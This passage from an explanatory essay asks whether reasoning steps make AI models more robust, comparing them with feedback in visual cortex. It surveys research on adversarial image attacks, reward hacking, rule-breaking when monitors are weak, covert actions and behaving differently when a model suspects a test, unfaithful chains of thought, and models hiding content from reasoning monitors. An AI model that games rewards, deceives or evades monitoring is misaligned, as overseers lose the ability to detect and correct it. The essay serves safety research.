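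Reasoning also hurt performance on two other tasks. In one, GPT-4o had to recognize strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern, and reasoning lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. In the other, it had to learn labels for vehicles when a simple rule worked for only 80% of them. It needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list without reasoning and 12.5 with it, apparently because it kept returning to the simple rule when it reasoned.

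Reasoning affected models differently from people on three further tasks. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing the contradiction, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairs from about 53% to 94% in one dataset. Reasoning made no clear difference when models judged how full a cup must be for water to reach the rim at a given tilt. It mostly helped models choose between apartments with long lists of features, which overload human memory but fit easily into a model's context. Liu and colleagues therefore use human failures as a guide to where models might fail, but do not take them as evidence that people and models think alike.

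None of these pictures was adversarial, and the models date from 2024. But an attacker who makes small changes to an image exploits visual detail, and the face task suggests that reasoning in words can make a model worse at using such detail. Reasoning in words may do less harm when the model has to tell a cat from a dog than when it compares two similar faces, because cats and dogs differ in features that are easy to name, such as muzzle shape.

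### Robots that reason before they move

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares three models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images. OpenVLA-OFT acts directly on its encoder's output. DeepThinkVLA writes a short plan before acting. RD-VLA runs a latent loop 12 times, which is closer to cortical recurrence. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

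| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (written plan) | RD-VLA (latent loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Heavy random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| Ten-step white-box attack, ε = 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

The model with the written plan did best under the stronger attack, but the plan may not be the reason. The three models differ in size, design and training, and there is only one of each kind. Under a simpler one-step attack, OpenVLA-OFT outperformed DeepThinkVLA, 83.5% to 55.8%. When the researchers switched off DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning, its performance under noise did not change detectably. They did not report the same comparison for the white-box attack, which would be better evidence of whether the plan protects the robot.

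Running the latent loop for longer did not help RD-VLA either. Under the white-box attack, it completed no tasks with 4, 8 or 12 passes. Relative to the size of the change to the image, the attack shifted the robot's commands by almost the same amount at all three settings. If errors had multiplied with every pass, 12 passes should have produced about twice the shift of eight. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the encoder and the state in which the loop settles. This result resembles the earlier calculation, in which the effect of an altered picture levels off instead of fading.

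A written plan might still be useful as a warning if it revealed that the robot had misperceived the scene. The researchers tested a check that compared the plan with the robot's instructions. It caught crude tampering with the text of the plan almost perfectly, but was only slightly better than chance at detecting one-step attacks on the image and no better than chance with heavy noise. The plan and the action came from the same corrupted features, so they tended to change together, and a model that misperceives a scene can describe it wrongly and then act consistently with that description.

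### Looking at the picture again

*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, contrasts models that encode an image only once, losing detail, with models that return to the image as they reason. The second kind can crop part of the image, enlarge it or highlight an object, then encode the result as new input. OpenAI's o3 popularized this approach. The limit on what reasoning can recover then no longer applies in the same form, because the new encoding may contain features that the first one lacked.

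Letting the model crop the image and process that region again is closer to what the brain does, though it resembles an eye movement more than cortical feedback. The model's first guess determines which region is cropped, much as a person unsure whether an animal is a dog might glance at its muzzle. But the crop goes through the same encoder in the same direction, and the first guess does not change how the encoder responds. If the attacker has altered the pixels inside the crop, the encoder receives altered input the second time too.

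A second look does help with some kinds of difficult image. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) found that even leading models did much worse on images that were rotated or corrupted. Training models to write code that transforms the image improved the performance of models in the Qwen family. A model that detects an upside-down page can rotate it and read it normally, but no such simple operation removes a perturbation of unknown form.

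The most direct test of cropping under attack gave mixed results. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that first choose the most relevant region of a picture, then answer using both the crop and the original. The study applied eight kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur and low contrast, and four white-box attacks on the encoder. Testing two models on four sets of questions gave 96 comparisons between answering with a crop and answering directly.

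They measured fragility as the share of a model's clean accuracy that it lost:

drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) / clean accuracy

The average drop was 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without, and cropping had the larger drop in 70 of the 96 comparisons. But the models that cropped were more accurate on the altered pictures in 79 of the 96, so cropping was usually the better choice for a user who cares only about correct answers.

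On one set of questions about text in photographs, cropping raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean pictures from 52.0% to 61.6%. Under one of the stronger attacks, accuracy was 19.0% with or without cropping. The individual comparisons are noisy, since some models apparently became more accurate when the picture was damaged, but the overall pattern is plausible. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most where the damage had caused the model to crop the wrong region, which spoiled the evidence it used afterwards.

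Adding crops from a separate program that locates objects raised accuracy by about 6% on average. A second system that processes the picture independently may therefore help more than having the first system examine it for longer. The attacker in these experiments altered only the original picture, and an attacker who also tried to misdirect the crop might do more damage.

It is also unclear how much current models use the crops they request. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call a cropping tool, but replaced every returned image with a note that the output had been skipped. On six visual tests, this model averaged 1.4 points more than a version that received the real crops. The paper also cites earlier work in which replacing crops with noise lowered the score on one test by only about half a point, and other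 work in which only 57% of crops contained the target object. Shao, Yang and colleagues think the benefit comes from the text of the request, in which the model states what it is looking for and where. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), in its review of related work, likewise attributes most of the gains from training with such tools to the model's own ability rather than to the returned images.

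These findings weaken the comparison with feedback, because a model that ignores a crop has not looked again. But they may reflect the tests more than the method. On one of the six tests, a search for small details in large pictures, the original model scored 80.6% by answering directly, compared with 78.5% after training with real crops. A model that can already answer such questions directly has little need for a second look. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current tests and call for tasks that can't be solved without the returned image.

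Adversarial images could provide such a task. Researchers could attack a model that can crop and transform the image, give it either real crops or blank ones, and see whether the real crops restore the right answer. Cropping or enlarging an image might disrupt a perturbation designed for the whole image, so the attacker should know which operations the model can use and design the perturbation to survive them.

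## What the steps are trained to do and whether they produce the answer

When Shao, Yang and colleagues trained a model to crop pictures, it did slightly better if every crop came back blank. A step that looks useful in a transcript may therefore add little to the answer. Extra steps can protect a system only if they include a relevant check and the answer depends on its result. Whether both conditions hold depends largely on training in a reasoning model, while in the brain it depends on evolution and on what the animal has seen.

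### What cortex can learn from images alone

Natural selection favoured animals that saw well enough to find food and avoid predators, and each animal's visual system adjusts to its surroundings as it grows. In those surroundings, edges usually continue behind whatever covers them, and an object is still the same object a moment later. A brain can learn these regularities without labels by predicting its input and correcting itself when a prediction is wrong.

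Predictive coding is an influential theory of how recurrent connections might do this. It is a specific form of the iterative inference that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe. In this theory, later areas send down predictions of the activity in earlier areas, and earlier areas send back the prediction errors. Rao and Ballard proposed a well-known version in 1999.

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, built predictive coding into image classifiers. After a first feedforward pass, each layer updates its activity m by a rule that, slightly simplified, is

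m(t+1) = μ m(t) + γF + βB − α∇ε

Here F is the signal from the layer below and B is the prediction from the layer above. The layer also predicts the activity of the layer below, and ε is the error in that prediction. Subtracting ∇ε changes m in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The four Greek coefficients set the strength of memory, forward signals, feedback and error correction.

The researchers trained the forward connections to classify clean photographs and the feedback connections to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. They then froze all the connections and used software to find the best four strengths for different amounts of noise. In a small network with three convolutional layers, the best setting gave feedback more weight as the noise increased. This network classified noisy pictures better than feedforward networks, including larger ones, and better than a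 version whose feedback connections had learned to classify instead of reconstruct.

Alamia and colleagues also attacked the small network, using its parameters and unrolling it over ten steps so that the attack took the feedback into account. Larger perturbations were needed to fool networks with stronger feedback. Error correction without feedback left the network about as fragile as a feedforward one, and adding error correction to a network with feedback made it slightly less robust. The researchers think the error signals emphasized the attacker's perturbation, which the feedback had not been trained to account for. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can help resist an attack that takes it into account, at least in a small network, but it doesn't support the error-correction part of predictive coding.

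Alamia and colleagues favour predictive coding, but neuroscientists disagree about it. Neurons often respond less to an expected image, as the theory implies, but recent exposure to a similar image may also reduce their response. It is hard to establish that cortex has separate neurons for predictions and errors. Feedback sometimes strengthens the response to an expected feature, which doesn't fit easily with versions of the theory in which a correct prediction cancels the signal it explains.

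Even if the theory is right, a brain that learns to predict natural images has not trained on images altered pixel by pixel to cause the largest possible error. Predators and prey deceive one another with camouflage, but any resistance to computed perturbations would be a by-product of learning to see.

### What a reward for the right answer teaches

A language model first learns to imitate text that includes many examples of people working through problems. Reinforcement learning then makes some of their habits more common in the model's output. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the developer scores only the final answer, not the individual steps.

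This can still teach a model to check its work. Suppose a model rechecks its arithmetic in a fraction f of its attempts. It succeeds with probability s₁ when it rechecks and s₀ when it doesn't, so its average reward is

J = f s₁ + (1 − f) s₀

If a single parameter θ controls the habit through f = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the effect of θ on the reward is

dJ/dθ = f(1 − f)(s₁ − s₀)

With f = 0.2, s₁ = 0.8 and s₀ = 0.6, this is 0.032. Because the number is positive, training makes rechecking more common. This sort of training gave an early version of DeepSeek-R1 habits such as reflecting on its steps and verifying them, without using human-written examples of reasoning.

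The formula applies to any habit, good or bad. If s₁ and s₀ are equal, training neither encourages the habit nor removes it. A model trained only on problems without attackers gets no reward for checking who wrote each part of its context, so it will learn to do this only if a more general habit of checking carries over. Similarly, a false sentence that has no effect on the answer doesn't reduce the model's reward.

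Shortcuts raise the reward when the scoring is imperfect. Suppose a developer tests a model's program on five inputs. The model could write a program that solves the problem or one that only stores the five expected outputs. If storing the outputs passes more often, training favours it. When another model scores the answers and can't verify them, a confident explanation may score higher than an admission of doubt. The reasoning then only has to lead to an answer that the grader scores highly.

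Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies this kind of analysis to agents. The agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule adds G to the mission reward, the monitor catches a fraction q of violations, and the penalty is P. Breaking the rule then pays on average whenever

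G > qP

If G is 1, P is 5 and q is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than G, so training favours breaking the rule. More training can make this worse, because the agent may get better at evading the monitor, which lowers q.

Baum argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. A chain of thought that excuses breaking the rule leads to more reward than one that applies the rule, so excuses become more common. The analysis does not show how often this happens. Perception seems less exposed, because an animal that persuades itself that a gap is narrow may still fall into it.

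### Rules that a model can consult

Developers can also train a model to reason about what it is allowed to do. OpenAI introduced a method for this, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It has four steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes reasoning that refers to them before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores these examples, and the developers keep the best.
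3. The developers train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, but leave out the rules, so the model has to learn their content.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers without seeing the reasoning.

OpenAI reported that o1, which it had trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier model GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The method targets two of the conditions that Zaremba and colleagues list for a safe answer: that the model has learned the specification and can apply it to a new case. The method can't settle what an ambiguous policy means.

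Visual cortex has no counterpart to this defence, because perception does not involve checking a policy. The scene determines whether the animal is a cat, and no rule gives one part of the image more authority than another. People can follow a rule such as "ignore the writing on that sign", but they apply it to what they have already seen.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used the method to train models against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that treating a situation as a test itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats a situation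 as real. This is close to Baum's worry that a model able to distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

A developer can also supply the rules with each request. In October 2025, OpenAI described gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models trained to reason from a policy that the user provides and label content accordingly. Changing a rule only requires editing the policy, not retraining the model, which is easier than changing what a visual cortex has learned.

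### What happened when graders could see the reasoning

The judge in deliberative alignment does not see the reasoning because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well. If the judge penalizes shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Training can favour the second option because the model still gets any reward the shortcut brings.

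OpenAI accidentally let the models that graded some of its training attempts see the reasoning as well as the output. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that this had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that its measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, mostly agrees with OpenAI but points out that a rare effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of those scores, which the measurements could not rule out, and that the whole run had ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess. The number of affected tokens would then be

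0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion

That might be enough to teach a model to completely stop mentioning an unwanted goal that it had mentioned only occasionally, while leaving the rest of its reasoning unchanged. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at about 3%. OpenAI's experiments count against it, since most of them used more affected examples than the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured still did not change. But OpenAI did not test whether a model stops mentioning rare, worrying things.

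Redwood Research also reports that Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders in 8% of the training episodes for several Claude models. Even when the reasoning is hidden from graders, training on the outputs can change how a model writes its reasoning.

### Whether the steps cause the answer

Researchers can test whether a process matters by interfering with it. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys worse at recognizing the images that IT represents late, so recognizing them depended on a recurrent circuit. In a language model, researchers can cut short, edit, or replace the reasoning, or they can insert something into the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

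*Think Before You Lie* (2026) uses a precise version of the first method. The researchers took dilemmas in which reasoning had changed a model's choice, then forced the model to answer at each sentence boundary in its reasoning. They recorded when the model first gave its final choice and when its choice stopped changing. They also counted the cases in which the instruction to reason changed the choice before the model had written anything. The written steps can't have caused those changes, though comparing only the answers with and without reasoning would make it look as if they had.

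Disturbing the text has a similar problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's actions depend on its reasoning by rewarding it more when disturbing the reasoning changed its behaviour more. This reward produced no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy alone, or even over the model before training. Most of the measured dependence came from the format of the reasoning, so a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of text in that position, regardless of its content.

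In an invented example, deleting the reasoning changes 30% of a model's decisions, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changes only 4%. Most of the 30% then comes from removing the text span, and little from removing the argument. A test without the filler would make the reasoning look much more important than it was. *Why2Speak* also found that three training runs with the same accuracy reward differed from one another more than the different rewards did, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward had worked.

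Llama 3 8B became much less accurate when Zhang, Tang and colleagues gave it the chain of thought from a different question, so some reasoning clearly matters. But even then, it answered many questions correctly.

Planted hints are the most relevant test for robustness, because a hint resembles a mild attack. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except that one contained a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or data that appeared to reveal which answer a grading program would mark correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

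Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Further reinforcement learning on final answers at first made Claude acknowledge hints more often, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a known flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

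These results show that the reasoning was an incomplete account of why the answer changed, but not that it had no effect. The hint may have biased the reasoning, which then led to the hinted answer, or the hint may have determined the answer before the model wrote a justification for it.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) provides evidence for the second possibility. The researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activations whether its reasoning would justify a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Probes that used only activations from before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better.

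If the activations predict a rationalization before the reasoning starts, at least part of the outcome is probably settled by then. However, the researchers don't know which features the probes rely on or whether those features cause the behaviour. GPT-5-nano is also a fairly weak reader to compare the probes with. According to the paper, extra inference-time compute may go into justifying an answer instead of improving it, which would waste the computation meant to provide the defence.

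### Why a step without influence cannot protect the answer

Let c be the chain of thought, x the prompt and a the answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the chain, then

p(a | x, c) = p(a | x)

for every chain the model might write. An attack that fools the quick response then succeeds equally often whether the chain overlooks the attack, describes it accurately or resolves to ignore it. This resembles the white-box case in which a model worked out 259 and then answered 42.

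Partial influence gives partial protection. Suppose the answer follows the conclusion of the reasoning with probability λ and follows the quick response otherwise. If an attack corrupts the reasoning with probability w and the quick response with probability v, its overall success rate is

λw + (1 − λ)v

Suppose w is 0.05 and v is 0.6. The attack then succeeds 5% of the time if the answer always follows the reasoning, 32.5% if it does so half the time, and 60% if it never does. A developer whose model follows its reasoning half the time could lower the success rate only to 30% by making the reasoning perfect, but to 5% by making the answer always follow the reasoning.

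In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks on the same model succeeded less often as it reasoned for longer, which is evidence that λ was well above zero on their tasks. Part of that benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the reasoning, because the network runs again for each token. Editing the chain while keeping its length fixed would separate these explanations. For instance, researchers could take successful defences, replace the sentences in which the model decides to ignore the planted text with neutral ones, and see whether the attack starts to work.

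### The advantage of reasoning that people can read

Supporters of written reasoning can reply that it needn't be a complete account to be useful. A person or an automatic monitor can read it, notice that an agent intends to obey a stranger's email, and stop the agent before it acts. Nobody can read the state of a visual cortex this way. A chain of thought can therefore protect a user even when it doesn't correct the model's answer, if it reveals the problem to whoever is monitoring the model.

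A chain of thought is most likely to reveal the problem when the model can't do the task without it. METR (2025), an organization that tests what AI models can do, describes a Google DeepMind study by Emmons and colleagues that found this. In one experiment, models had to solve a difficult science problem in one subject while making their reasoning look as if it were about another. A monitor looked for signs of the real subject. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade the monitor unaided, because they needed to write out the science to solve the problem.

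This protection may be weaker against prompt injection. Following an instruction in an email takes much less thought than solving a hard science problem, so a model can do it without writing anything revealing. Attacks that require an agent to plan many actions should leave more evidence in its reasoning.

The advantage is also shrinking as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request, which was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide things from a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, was less optimistic. It found that better pretraining and some changes in network design let models solve more problems without writing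 any steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI acknowledges that measuring these two abilities is an imperfect substitute for testing how well a monitor would do in practice, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion a month later. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some have weakened faster than the researchers expected. Newer models solve much harder problems without written steps,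 and they are better at leaving specific content out of their reasoning when told to. They still have trouble doing this when the reasoning is very long. These tests also don't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

Changes in network design could bring reasoning models closer to cortex in this respect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. If the report is right, the model does some of its intermediate work in repeated passes that produce no text, as in latent reasoning. This would make those steps harder for outsiders to read or imitate, but it would also prevent the developer's monitors from reading them.

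Training may recover some of what is lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, which reduces the risk of teaching the model to fool the monitor.

They tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for reasons such as compression or earlier training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This greater relevance matters for robustness as well as oversight because it could raise λ. However, a model that has already decided can write reasoning that predicts its decision perfectly without causing it. To show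 that the training made the reasoning a better defence, someone would need to attack the same models with and without edits to their reasoning.
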